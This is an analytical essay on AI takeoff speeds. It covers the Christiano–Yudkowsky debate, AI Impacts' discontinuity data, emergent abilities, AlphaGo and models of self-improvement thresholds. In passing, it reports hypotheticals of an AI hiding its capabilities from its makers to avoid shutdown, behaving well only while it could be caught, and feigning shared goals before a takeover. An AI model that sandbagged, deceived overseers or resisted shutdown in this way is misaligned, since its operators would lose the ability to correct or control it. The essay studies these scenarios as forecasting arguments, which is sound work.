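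Yudkowsky's deeper worry was that people may learn only afterwards which measure shows smooth progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark. In the year its IQ rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Researchers who later find the right measure will see a constant rate of progress, but that won't have helped anyone who lived through the transformation.

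Some forecasters therefore distinguish a capabilities takeoff, which is a rise in what AI could readily do, from an impact takeoff, which is a rise in what AI actually changes in some part of the world. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's intellectual work to all of it within three years, but organisations take ten years to hand the work over. They may have to reorganise, get regulators' approval, overcome workers' resistance and decide how far to trust the AI. Engineers who test the AI will see a much more sudden takeoff than economists who study employment.

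Impact can also rise more abruptly than capability. A company might keep its best systems for its own research and later start selling them all at once. AI systems that had only pretended to share their operators' goals might stop cooperating once they could win. Yudkowsky gave an example in which a gradual change in ability produces an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that can conceal 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it if it misbehaved, but it loses that reason once it is certain it can conceal everything.

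Yudkowsky expected regulation to widen the gap between capability and impact. He thought researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would change little. He also thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. If he is right, economic output could stay close to its trend until very late, and Christiano's output test would give almost no warning. His argument requires that AI have few large uses that regulators can't block. Christiano suggested several, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

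### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models seem to lack it and larger models suddenly have it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises an argument among commenters about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose abilities surprised many of them. Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

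The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's abilities from that trend, because a small reduction in prediction error might make a useless model useful, and no researcher knew beforehand where such thresholds were. In the essay's example, perplexity falls by one point a year from 100 to 80, and the AI remains useless. The next year it falls to 79, and the AI is strong enough to take over the world.

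In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that some of the sharp jumps in reported abilities vanish under another metric. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that a problem has 20 steps, that a model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others, and that examiners give credit only for a perfect answer:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
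|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 12% |
| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

An examiner who gave credit for each correct step would see a model improve from good to very good. The same model would seem to go from hopeless to competent if the examiner gave credit only for perfect answers.

This partly explains such jumps, but they may still matter. Someone who needs a working computer program has little use for one that crashes at the last step, so the all-or-nothing score is a reasonable measure of how useful the model is to them. The finer measure helps forecasters see a jump in advance. If they had known the success rate for each step and how many steps the task required, they could have predicted roughly when models would start to succeed.

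Gwern's objection still applies if nobody knows which level of the smooth measure corresponds to which ability. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people would have needed to watch the same thing happen on a few other planets before they could use the trend lines to predict the jumps. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in things people care about, such as the jobs AI does and how much people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. That's a fair demand, because a forecast is very hard to test if the forecaster rejects every available measure. But the ability that worries Yudkowsky most is taking over the world, and nobody has a tested scale for how close an AI is to being able to do that.

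### AlphaGo from inside and outside

In early 2016, Google's AI lab DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, a three-time European champion at the board game Go, 5–0 in formal games. The president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". Experts including Rémi Coulom, who had written the rival program Crazy Stone, had expected such a victory to take another decade.

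Just before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage examined how large the jump in Go performance was in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). DeepMind had tested versions of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The smallest used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip. Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of one of them, Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any other Go program Brundage knew of. The additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's level.

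DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program. Facebook's program had still risen two or three ranks in a few months, using methods similar to some of AlphaGo's. So anyone who followed computer Go closely already knew that progress had sped up. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in ratings and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was only about a year too early.

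Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. He couldn't tell whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for the extra people, data and hardware, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously. His analysis makes the algorithmic advance look smaller, but AlphaGo's opponents still faced the whole increase in playing strength.

DeepMind's staff had much better information than the public. They experienced the development that shocked the public as a series of experiments, and they could play the current AlphaGo against the version from the previous October to see how far it had improved. About half an hour before Lee resigned one of the games, AlphaGo's internal estimates had convinced them that it was winning, while expert commentators were still unsure.

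In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go. In his view, many incremental steps led to it, but they wouldn't form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. Christiano thought such a jump was normal when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that it amounted to a few years of progress. In a later conversation, he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky still seemed to be overestimating the jump.

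For takeoff, what matters is whether one project could again put in far more effort than everyone before it. Christiano expected AI companies to be investing so heavily by then that nobody could repeat AlphaGo's leap. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over all previous years to $1 trillion in a single year.

The timing of releases can also create jumps. If a company improves a model by 5 per cent every month but releases a new version only once a year, its customers see annual gains of about 80 per cent. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued briefly about this in the case of Codex, an OpenAI system that writes computer code. Yudkowsky said that it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano answered that such models improve continuously as developers make them larger. Yudkowsky replied that he was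 comparing Codex with the coding assistants previously available to the public, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each visible step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release a system.

Even a company's own staff may not see their AI's real progress if it deceives them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. The AI expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, and expects its makers to shut it down if they realise how close it is. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less capable than it is for a year. Its real ability would follow a regular curve, but its makers would see a plateau and then an attack.

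### The choice of past trend

People also disagree about which past trend to extrapolate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* states that the group uses judgement to decide how to extrapolate past progress. Its example is a 2007 jump in chess programs, which it puts at a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* instead reports a four-year discontinuity in 2008. The difference is small, but chess is an unusually easy case because it has a standard rating system and decades of records.

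For most of the last ten thousand years, world output took many centuries to double, and it now doubles about every 25 years. One can read this history as a single hyperbolic trend, in which growth has always tended to speed up as the economy became larger, or as a very long period of slow growth that ended with a break at the Industrial Revolution. Figures for the distant past are rough estimates, which makes it difficult to rule out either reading.

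The growth trend people extrapolate affects how they classify a future takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano calling AI another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth the world is already experiencing. Someone who extrapolates the steady growth of recent decades would call the same step a discontinuity. The essay also jokes that the Industrial Revolution is invisible on a graph of British economic output because the line looks like one smooth exponential, though most historians would say that something important happened in Britain.

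A long trend can also end without warning. As the essay notes, the world's population grew at a fixed rate for a very long time, until around 1960. Showing that an advance continues a trend doesn't explain why the trend continued, and it gives only limited reason to expect the trend to continue again.

### The 5 per cent loop in monthly reports

Suppose that an observer has no access to the loop with 5 per cent steps except through a report every 30 days. The last one arrives a day early, on day 209, because on paper capability becomes infinite on day 210. Rounded figures from the curve 210/(210 − t) give these reports:

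| Day | Capability, compared with the start | Gain since the last report | Generations completed since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 17% | 3 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 20% | 3 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 25% | 5 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 33% | 6 |
| 150 | 3.5 | 50% | 8 |
| 180 | 7 | 100% | 14 |
| 209 | over 200 | about 2,900% | 70 |

For the first four months, the reader of these reports sees an AI that improves quickly but not astonishingly. In the last 29 days, its capability rises about thirtyfold. The self-improvement loop produces 70 generations in those 29 days, and each is 5 per cent better than the one before, as were the three generations of the first month.

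Whether the last report is a surprise depends on the baseline. One forecaster might notice on day 180 that capability has just doubled in a month, and predict that it will double again to 14. It will instead rise to over 200, about fifteen times the forecast. At one doubling a month, the rise from 7 to over 200 would have taken almost five months, so by AI Impacts' method this is a discontinuity.

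Another forecaster might divide 1 by each month's capability. The results are 6/7, 5/7, 4/7, 3/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which fall on a straight line that reaches zero on day 210. By that baseline, the last report is exactly on trend. The two forecasters use the same clock, measure and information, but reach opposite conclusions about whether the takeoff was continuous.

The second forecaster isn't necessarily better at mathematics, because neither forecaster could have worked out from the six reports which baseline to use. They would have needed to know how long each generation took and how much shorter it could become. In the version of the example with a minimum of one day per generation, the first six reports are identical, because the minimum makes no difference until about day 189. But capability is only about 28 on day 210 and about 120 on day 240. The forecaster who predicted another doubling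 is wrong by a factor of two, and the one who expected capability to approach infinity is wrong by much more.

### Continuous processes that still overwhelm people

Much of the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky kept returning to the same points because Christiano defended continuity and Yudkowsky defended sudden events, and these positions didn't always contradict each other. Yudkowsky granted that some step of any process will be "continuous on some level", but insisted that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." He compared this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A smaller event may have foreshadowed them, but the world didn't respond to the two in proportion to their size.

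Christiano was predicting how fast AI improvement as a whole would go. He expected that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped design chips, and so let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two, would fulfil this prediction. Christiano said it would only if the entire field moved twice as fast. They had argued for some time about whether progress would be continuous before they established which kind of progress they meant.

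A reader of the debate complained that they were treating continuous models and discrete events as alternatives, although continuous models often contain abrupt changes. Water gets steadily hotter as it takes in heat, until it reaches its boiling point and turns to steam. For AI, the reader offered a deliberately simple equation:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which humans improve it, and r is the efficiency with which AI improves itself. The graph is almost a straight line while a is small, because nearly all progress comes from humans, and growth becomes exponential once a is large and AI makes nearly all the progress.

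Suppose that a starts at zero, h is 1 unit a year and r is 1 per year. After t years, a equals e^t − 1. It reaches 1 after about eight months, when AI is responsible for half of the current progress. After ten years a is about 22,000, whereas humans alone would have brought it to 10. The curve is smooth throughout, and the human contribution stays constant but becomes a negligible share of progress. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model to discuss, but said that it didn't undermine his position, since his own models had similar transitions.

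Yudkowsky's preferred comparison was a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 10,000 generations, none would be left if each neutron led on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, but there would be about 22 million if each led to 1.001. A tiny change in design therefore makes an enormous difference to the result, even though the formula connecting them is continuous.

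The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction may not fit AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that self-improvement has no equivalent of neutrons decaying. An AI that makes a discovery doesn't lose it, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already above the threshold in some sense, and what matters is how long each discovery takes. The AI can still run out of discoveries to make, but that is different from a chain reaction dying out.

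### What a fuller description would settle

Some of these disputes disappear once people say what they mean. AlphaGo shocked the public, was perhaps a few years ahead of the ratings trend, and may have been close to what one should have expected from so much hardware and effort. All of these can be true. Chess programs can improve linearly in Elo and exponentially in another measure. The first six reports on the 5 per cent loop are the same with or without a minimum generation time. The forecasters can stop arguing about the word "discontinuous" once each writes down a predicted figure for day 209.

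Other disagreements would remain even if everyone described and timed progress in the same way, because they are about which systems people will build and use. Christiano predicted that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done it first. Yudkowsky expected that the decisive prototype might have no such predecessor. But Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused for some unrelated reason to use AI in AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

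Whether people will stay coupled to AI is also a question of fact, though people in different professions and countries may answer it differently. The choice of measure depends partly on what people value. Economists, AI developers and people who fear for human survival have good reasons to watch different things, and even with complete information they might not agree on which graph to use to judge whether a takeoff was sudden.

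## Is any part of the distinction the same for every observer?

If whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on the clock, the measure and the baseline, then "continuous" and "discontinuous" may describe only the people who use the words. A LessWrong commenter made this objection in 2020, under an essay that defended the distinction. On this view, every takeoff is continuous at one scale and discontinuous at another. The commenter wrote that a self-improving computer, seen closely enough, is electrons and silicon atoms whose wavefunctions change continuously, but that on the timescale of evolution, the whole passage from sharpened sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous.

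### Zooming in and out

We can't use mathematics to choose the right scale, because mathematical continuity concerns arbitrarily short intervals, and nobody measures AI over those. The commenter asked whether AI progress occurs during a microsecond in which a self-improving program only clears unused data from its memory. Anyone who draws a curve of AI progress has to decide what the curve does in that microsecond, and this decision determines whether the curve is continuous.

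Better data wouldn't help. A score on a 100-question test can only rise by whole questions, so it always jumps, but one can also draw a smooth curve through any finite list of scores. The score will jump and the physics of the chips will be smooth whether the takeoff lasts a century or an afternoon, so neither property can distinguish one takeoff from another.

The objection works against the mathematical sense of "continuous", but if it also worked against the ordinary sense, it would rule out useful distinctions such as the one between rusting and burning. Both are reactions with oxygen that look smooth at the scale of atoms and are over in an instant on a geological timescale. Chemists still distinguish them, partly because a fire gives off heat fast enough to keep itself going. There might be a similar fact about AI that holds at every scale.

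The essay's author conceded that "continuous" is a vague, high-level term. Because it describes whether existing trends will continue, the author thought it made much more sense in predictions than in accounts of the past.

The part about prediction seems right, though it doesn't depend on wavefunctions. A forecaster who expects a continuous takeoff has said roughly how good next year's systems will be, and that forecast can turn out to be wrong. But the author conceded too much about the past. A historian can pick any date and work out what people should have expected from the figures they had then. With hindsight, though, one can nearly always find a curve that passes through the surprising point. A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing down the trend beforehand, and a historian can avoid it by applying the same rule to every case.

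The commenter also proposed a harder test. Suppose somebody runs a program that gains total power over the world within a millisecond, and a survivor insists that the improvement was continuous, only very fast. What evidence could settle the matter? If "continuous" is about trends, the event was discontinuous whatever happened inside the millisecond, because no ordinary trend pointed to it.

The author reached the same conclusion for a different reason. Such an event would suggest that some AI systems "fizzle out" when they try to design better AI, while others keep finding improvements by themselves. Someone who could inspect the AI's workings during the takeoff might confirm this. But this is a claim about a mechanism, and it can be true or false whether or not the trend breaks. A company that suddenly used a hundred times as much computing power might break the trend even if there were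 no divide between the two kinds of system. A system might also cross that divide so slowly that the trend barely changed. The author had in effect given two definitions, one about the trend and one about the mechanism, and only the first needs a baseline.

### How many years early did the advance come?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) uses one procedure to measure the size of jumps in many technologies. The researchers choose a measure, collect its records, and decide what shape the past trend has. They then calculate how early each new record came. In their example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years instead of five, so the new record came 95 years early.

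Counting in years makes the result independent of the units. It is still 95 years if switching to a smaller unit doubles all the figures. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump robust if the new record is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a century or more. There were 88 such jumps in all, which came from 63 events. But only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

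- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so these figures overstate how common jumps are. Even so, the chance of a large, robust jump in a given trend was only about one in a thousand per year. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies, but estimates that perhaps four would pass AI Impacts' test and says even four may be too many. The two AI trends AI Impacts studied, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more. Two trends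 are very little evidence about AI, but the general record gives no reason to expect a huge jump by default.

Some of the most impressive jumps shrink or disappear if one changes the measure or the baseline:

| Advance | Size of the jump | With another measure or baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Great Eastern | about 400 years in ship size | 11 or 13 years, if one expected ship size to grow hyperbolically |
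| First transatlantic telegraph | about 2,000 years in the speed of a short message | none for messages of more than about 1,400 words, which a ship carried faster |
| Nuclear weapons | about 7,000 years in energy for a given weight of explosive | no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness |

The Great Eastern is the most instructive case for takeoff. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. But the comparison is with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern appeared a little over a decade before that date, so on this baseline it could not have been much more than a decade early, however large its builders had made it. Likewise, if someone expects AI to approach infinity in twelve years, no advance today can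 be more than twelve years ahead of their trend.

Grace also found jumps that came from two gradual trends. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes got steadily faster, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when one crossed about four times as fast as the record liner. Years of gradual improvement in speed had no effect on the Atlantic record until range passed a threshold, so they appeared in the record as a single jump. Missiles produced a similar jump, which Grace thinks anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted.

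An AI's skill at research could follow the same pattern. It might improve gradually for years while the AI failed to complete any whole project, and then suddenly speed up research. Observers would see a jump if they tracked completed projects, but a gradual trend if they tracked the skill.

On its page about the likelihood of a jump, AI Impacts lists the intelligence explosion among the reasons people give for expecting one. It grants that a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but adds that it could seem much like one to people if growth became fast enough soon enough. The LessWrong commenter made nearly the same point in September 2024.

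The group doesn't find the argument convincing. It says that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate events. It would reconsider if someone found a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or built quantitative models that predicted one. That seems a reasonable starting point, but the rarity of runaway loops is weak evidence about a particular loop once we know how it works.

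AI Impacts' measure can also miss runaway loops, because its survey recorded only jumps of at least ten years. In the loop with 5 per cent steps and no minimum generation time, the final report came about four months early for the forecaster who expected capability to keep doubling every month, and less than two years early for one who extrapolated the much slower growth of the first month.

This result is odd for a process that goes to infinity the next day. The measure divides the surprise by the past rate of progress, which a runaway loop has already raised. Ten years of progress is a modest amount in bridge-building, but at one doubling a month it is a factor of about 10^36.

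The same arithmetic applies to real AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose 5.9 points, from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 in September 2024. The earlier trend of about 8 points a year would have added 2 points in those three months, so the excess was about 4 points, or half a year of progress at the earlier rate.

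That is a noticeable acceleration but a very small jump by historical standards. A ten-year jump would have required about 80 extra points. Someone who had expected 16 points a year would have seen an excess of less than 2 points, or about six weeks of progress at that rate. An index built from other benchmarks might have shown a larger jump or none, and a point near 130 may not represent as much real ability as a point near 100.

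Two people who use the same clock, measure and baseline must therefore get the same size for a break, but no single size holds for every choice of the three.

### How good is the version just before?

Christiano doesn't refer to trends when he says that a slightly worse version usually comes first. He also thinks this version will be almost as useful. He argues that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier. That would have paid for an AI that could merely transform the world, and it would have earned enormous profits during those six months.

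Yudkowsky mostly accepts that worse versions come first, but he denies that they need to be of much use. He says there was an almost critical nuclear pile one hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that uses 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have far less than 95 per cent of the ability, and its ability may have far less than 95 per cent of the effect.

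These are good counterexamples to the claim that a near miss is always nearly as useful. They are weaker evidence about what usually happens, because he chose them to make the point. The Wright brothers' first successful aeroplane was also feeble, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic came 16 years later. Whatever threshold they crossed in 1903, the useful versions came much later and improved step by step.

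A similar disagreement arose over cars and horses in a discussion of the takeoff debate. One participant saw a continuous history, with many bad cars before the good ones. Another answered that the bad cars had attracted little attention, and that someone with money in horses had no reason to worry until cars became good. Both accepted that the bad cars existed, but they disagreed about whether those cars had given anyone a useful warning.

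Yudkowsky's favourite example is the human brain. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the same "brain tech" but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for the ability to do useful work such as engineering. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find the slightly worse version that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that a fairly small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life can produce one able to learn nuclear physics.

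Neither reply settles the matter. Christiano explains why the human leap might not happen again, but doesn't show that it won't. Yudkowsky shows that at least one design has such a leap near it, but not that AI developers will find a design like that before they have built weaker general systems and sold them for years.

They also mean different things by "first". Yudkowsky complains that Christiano shifts from "before" to "five years before" without saying so, when it might be five days. In the loop with 5 per cent steps, for example, at any point after the first few months, an AI half as capable as the current one existed about 14 generations earlier. That was a month earlier on day 180, but only a day earlier on day 209.

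Measured in the AI's own steps, each system is always equally close to the next. In calendar time, the gap shrinks from a month, during which a company could sell the earlier system, to a single night. Nobody could regulate a system that is obsolete by the next morning, make six months of profits from it or learn much from its mistakes. Christiano's argument therefore requires steps that are both small and far enough apart in time for people to do something with the intermediate systems.

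A predecessor's capabilities, and how long it existed before something better replaced it, are the same for every observer. Whether it was "almost as useful" depends partly on what someone wanted it for. An almost critical nuclear pile is useless as a source of power, but physicists can learn a great deal from one.

### Loops that die out and loops that keep going

The distinction most likely to be the same for every observer is between feedback loops that die out and those that sustain themselves. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) illustrates it with the first nuclear pile to reach criticality, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium.

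When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile and others split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Fermi calculated that k, the multiplication factor, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, his team pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing, which it did. He let the pile run for 28 minutes with k at 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

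Fourteen doublings are an increase by a factor of about 16,000. If k had been 0.9994 instead, each initial neutron would have led to about 1,700 in total and then no more.

The team moved the rod by inches, k rose gradually, and the pen on the chart recorder climbed without a break. The reaction wasn't especially fast at first. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes more than a thousand generations to double. This kind of threshold determines whether a process keeps going, but not how quickly.

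This also makes the threshold independent of the observer. Everyone who watches for long enough will agree on whether the reaction dies out, even if some count minutes and others generations, or some plot the neutrons on an ordinary scale and others on a logarithmic one.

How fast the growth is still matters to anyone nearby. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes a scenario in which an unforeseen effect pushes the neutron multiplication factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can drop in more neutron-absorbing cadmium. At 1.02, the number of neutrons doubles every 35 generations. Fermi's reaction grew slowly because he knew roughly where the threshold was and passed it by a tiny margin. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that Fermi had a precise theory, while Yudkowsky had no comparable calculation for AI.

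People sometimes confuse the pile with a different nuclear discontinuity. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best explosive was about 4,500 times as effective. The jump had little to do with critical mass, as Grace argued in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and no source of energy lay in between. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb, so even if bombs had gained power gradually over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The pile therefore supports the idea that one system can pass a threshold and then run by itself, but it gives no reason to think that AI will arrive as abruptly as the bomb did.

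### A threshold for self-improvement

A simple model shows what such a threshold could mean for AI. Suppose that every improvement to an AI leads on average to m further improvements in the next round, all of the same size. If people contribute one improvement and then stop, the total after a number of rounds is:

| m | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
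| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | about 2.1 million |

With m at 0.99, the loop eventually turns one human improvement into a hundred and then stops, while at 1.01 it never stops unless something outside the model intervenes. Yet after ten rounds the two totals differ by only about 9 per cent, so a researcher with slightly noisy data couldn't tell them apart.

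This bears on Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. One reader of the debate wondered why these should be separate stages, since a small avalanche may precede a large one but may also just be the first part of it. The table supports this objection. In the last row, the AI would look like a modest self-improver after ten rounds and a spectacular one later, though the loop is the same. The objection doesn't change the threshold and only means that a weak start doesn't prove the loop is weak.

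The model also partly supports Christiano's view. Below the threshold, AI multiplies human progress by 1/(1 − m), once the rounds have had time to run. That is a factor of 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If m rose by 0.01 a year, the world would spend a decade with m between 0.9 and 1, and AI research would already be many times as productive as people alone could make it. But if one new AI system took m from 0.5 to 1.1, the only warning would be that progress had at most doubled.

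Issawiki's *Progress in self-improvement* describes both sides of this disagreement. People who expect a continuous takeoff point out that software which improves itself badly already exists, and they expect it to get steadily better. Their opponents may reply that there is only a narrow window between useless and strongly superhuman self-improvement. In the simple model, the important question is how long AI developers spend in that window, and we can't infer that from the existence of a threshold alone. Fermi could approach his threshold gradually by moving a rod, but AI developers might approach theirs in a few large steps, one for each new model.

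Yudkowsky called the comparison with neutrons inexact. A uranium pile repeats the same reaction, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so the AI has to find a new one each time. He suggested taking a broad view and asking for the average multiplication factor, k. In a pile, k depends on the uranium, the graphite and the rods, so it changes little as the neutrons multiply. In a self-improving AI, the average may change because the growing AI is also what produces the further improvements. One commenter thought fire was a better comparison, because heat from burning makes more fuel burn.

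As the loop runs, m may rise if each generation is a better researcher than the last, or fall if ideas get harder to find. A loop could therefore cross the threshold in either direction, possibly several times.

Economists work with a more careful version of this. Ord explains where the exponent r in the equation dA/dt = kA^r comes from in some recent models. There, A is the efficiency with which an AI uses computation, and the AI is already as good at research as a person. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that can run at once. Two effects reduce the benefit. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so research output grows only in proportion to their number raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. Good ideas also get harder to find as A rises, by an amount β. The result is

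r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, and slower if λ is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, ten doublings take about seven and a half years and thirty take about 13. If the two values are swapped, ten doublings take about 14 years and thirty take about 97. A small change in either number therefore has a modest effect early on and a much larger one later. Ord warns that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour but doesn't account for AI getting more intelligent, so the real threshold might be different.

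Whether r is above or below 1 depends more on how an observer measures time than on how they measure progress. If one forecaster tracks A and another tracks its square, they will find different values of r, but both values will be on the same side of 1. But the loop with 5 per cent steps has an r of 2 in calendar time and grows only exponentially when time is counted in generations. So people using different clocks can disagree about whether a loop is accelerating, but not about whether it eventually runs out of improvements. Even a loop with r below 1 doesn't run out in this model, since its doublings just take longer and longer. Observers will therefore agree on whether a loop fizzles if "fizzling" means stopping, but not necessarily if it means slowing down.

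### What would Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about?

If both men agreed on a complete record of AI progress up to today, including every test score, dollar of revenue and generation time, they would have nothing left to dispute about the size of past jumps. Each could work out how early any advance came on the other's baseline, and they would get the same number.

Observers would also agree about which near misses people had built and what those systems were useful for. They could still argue about versions nobody had built, and about whether the next important system would have a useful predecessor, but that argument is mostly about thresholds. Yudkowsky expects some near misses to be useless because he thinks small differences in design can separate an AI that needs constant help from one that keeps improving by itself. Christiano expects the transition between them to take long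 enough for the intermediate systems to transform the world.

The dispute about thresholds would remain almost unchanged, because the same early measurements are compatible with a self-improvement loop that stops and one that continues. Christiano can accept that a threshold exists, so the dispute is mostly about how close today's systems are to it, how quickly developers will pass through the region around it, and how far beyond it the first self-sustaining loop will be. Better graphs of capability won't answer those questions by themselves. Researchers would have to find out how much of each new improvement comes from the AI's earlier improvements and how much comes from the people, chips and money that companies keep adding.

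## How much does a self-improvement loop need from outside?

The commenter on Arnold's post thought that almost nothing besides the AI is relevant to a hard takeoff. This could mean that AI systems do all the research, or that one project gets ahead by its own efforts and gains little from anyone else's AI. If the AIs of a hundred companies read one another's papers, they might need no human researchers but still depend heavily on each other.

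### Can one project outgrow the world?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts, mostly from 2008, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

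The closest real example Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped them much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

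Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and on how much each success helps with the next. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's mouse didn't change the brains that would design the next mouse, whereas an AI that rewrote its own source code would change the designer. He also argued that natural selection produced human brains without needing exponentially more time for each improvement, so he saw no reason to assume an AI would face such steep diminishing returns.

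Hanson answered that an AI able to change itself might lack the wisdom to make useful changes. He guessed that industry grew out of networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that clever tools aren't enough, but it is weaker evidence about tools that invent, because his left all the inventing to people. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution covers only how human brains came to exist, and much of what people have done with them since has relied on the large communities Hanson described.

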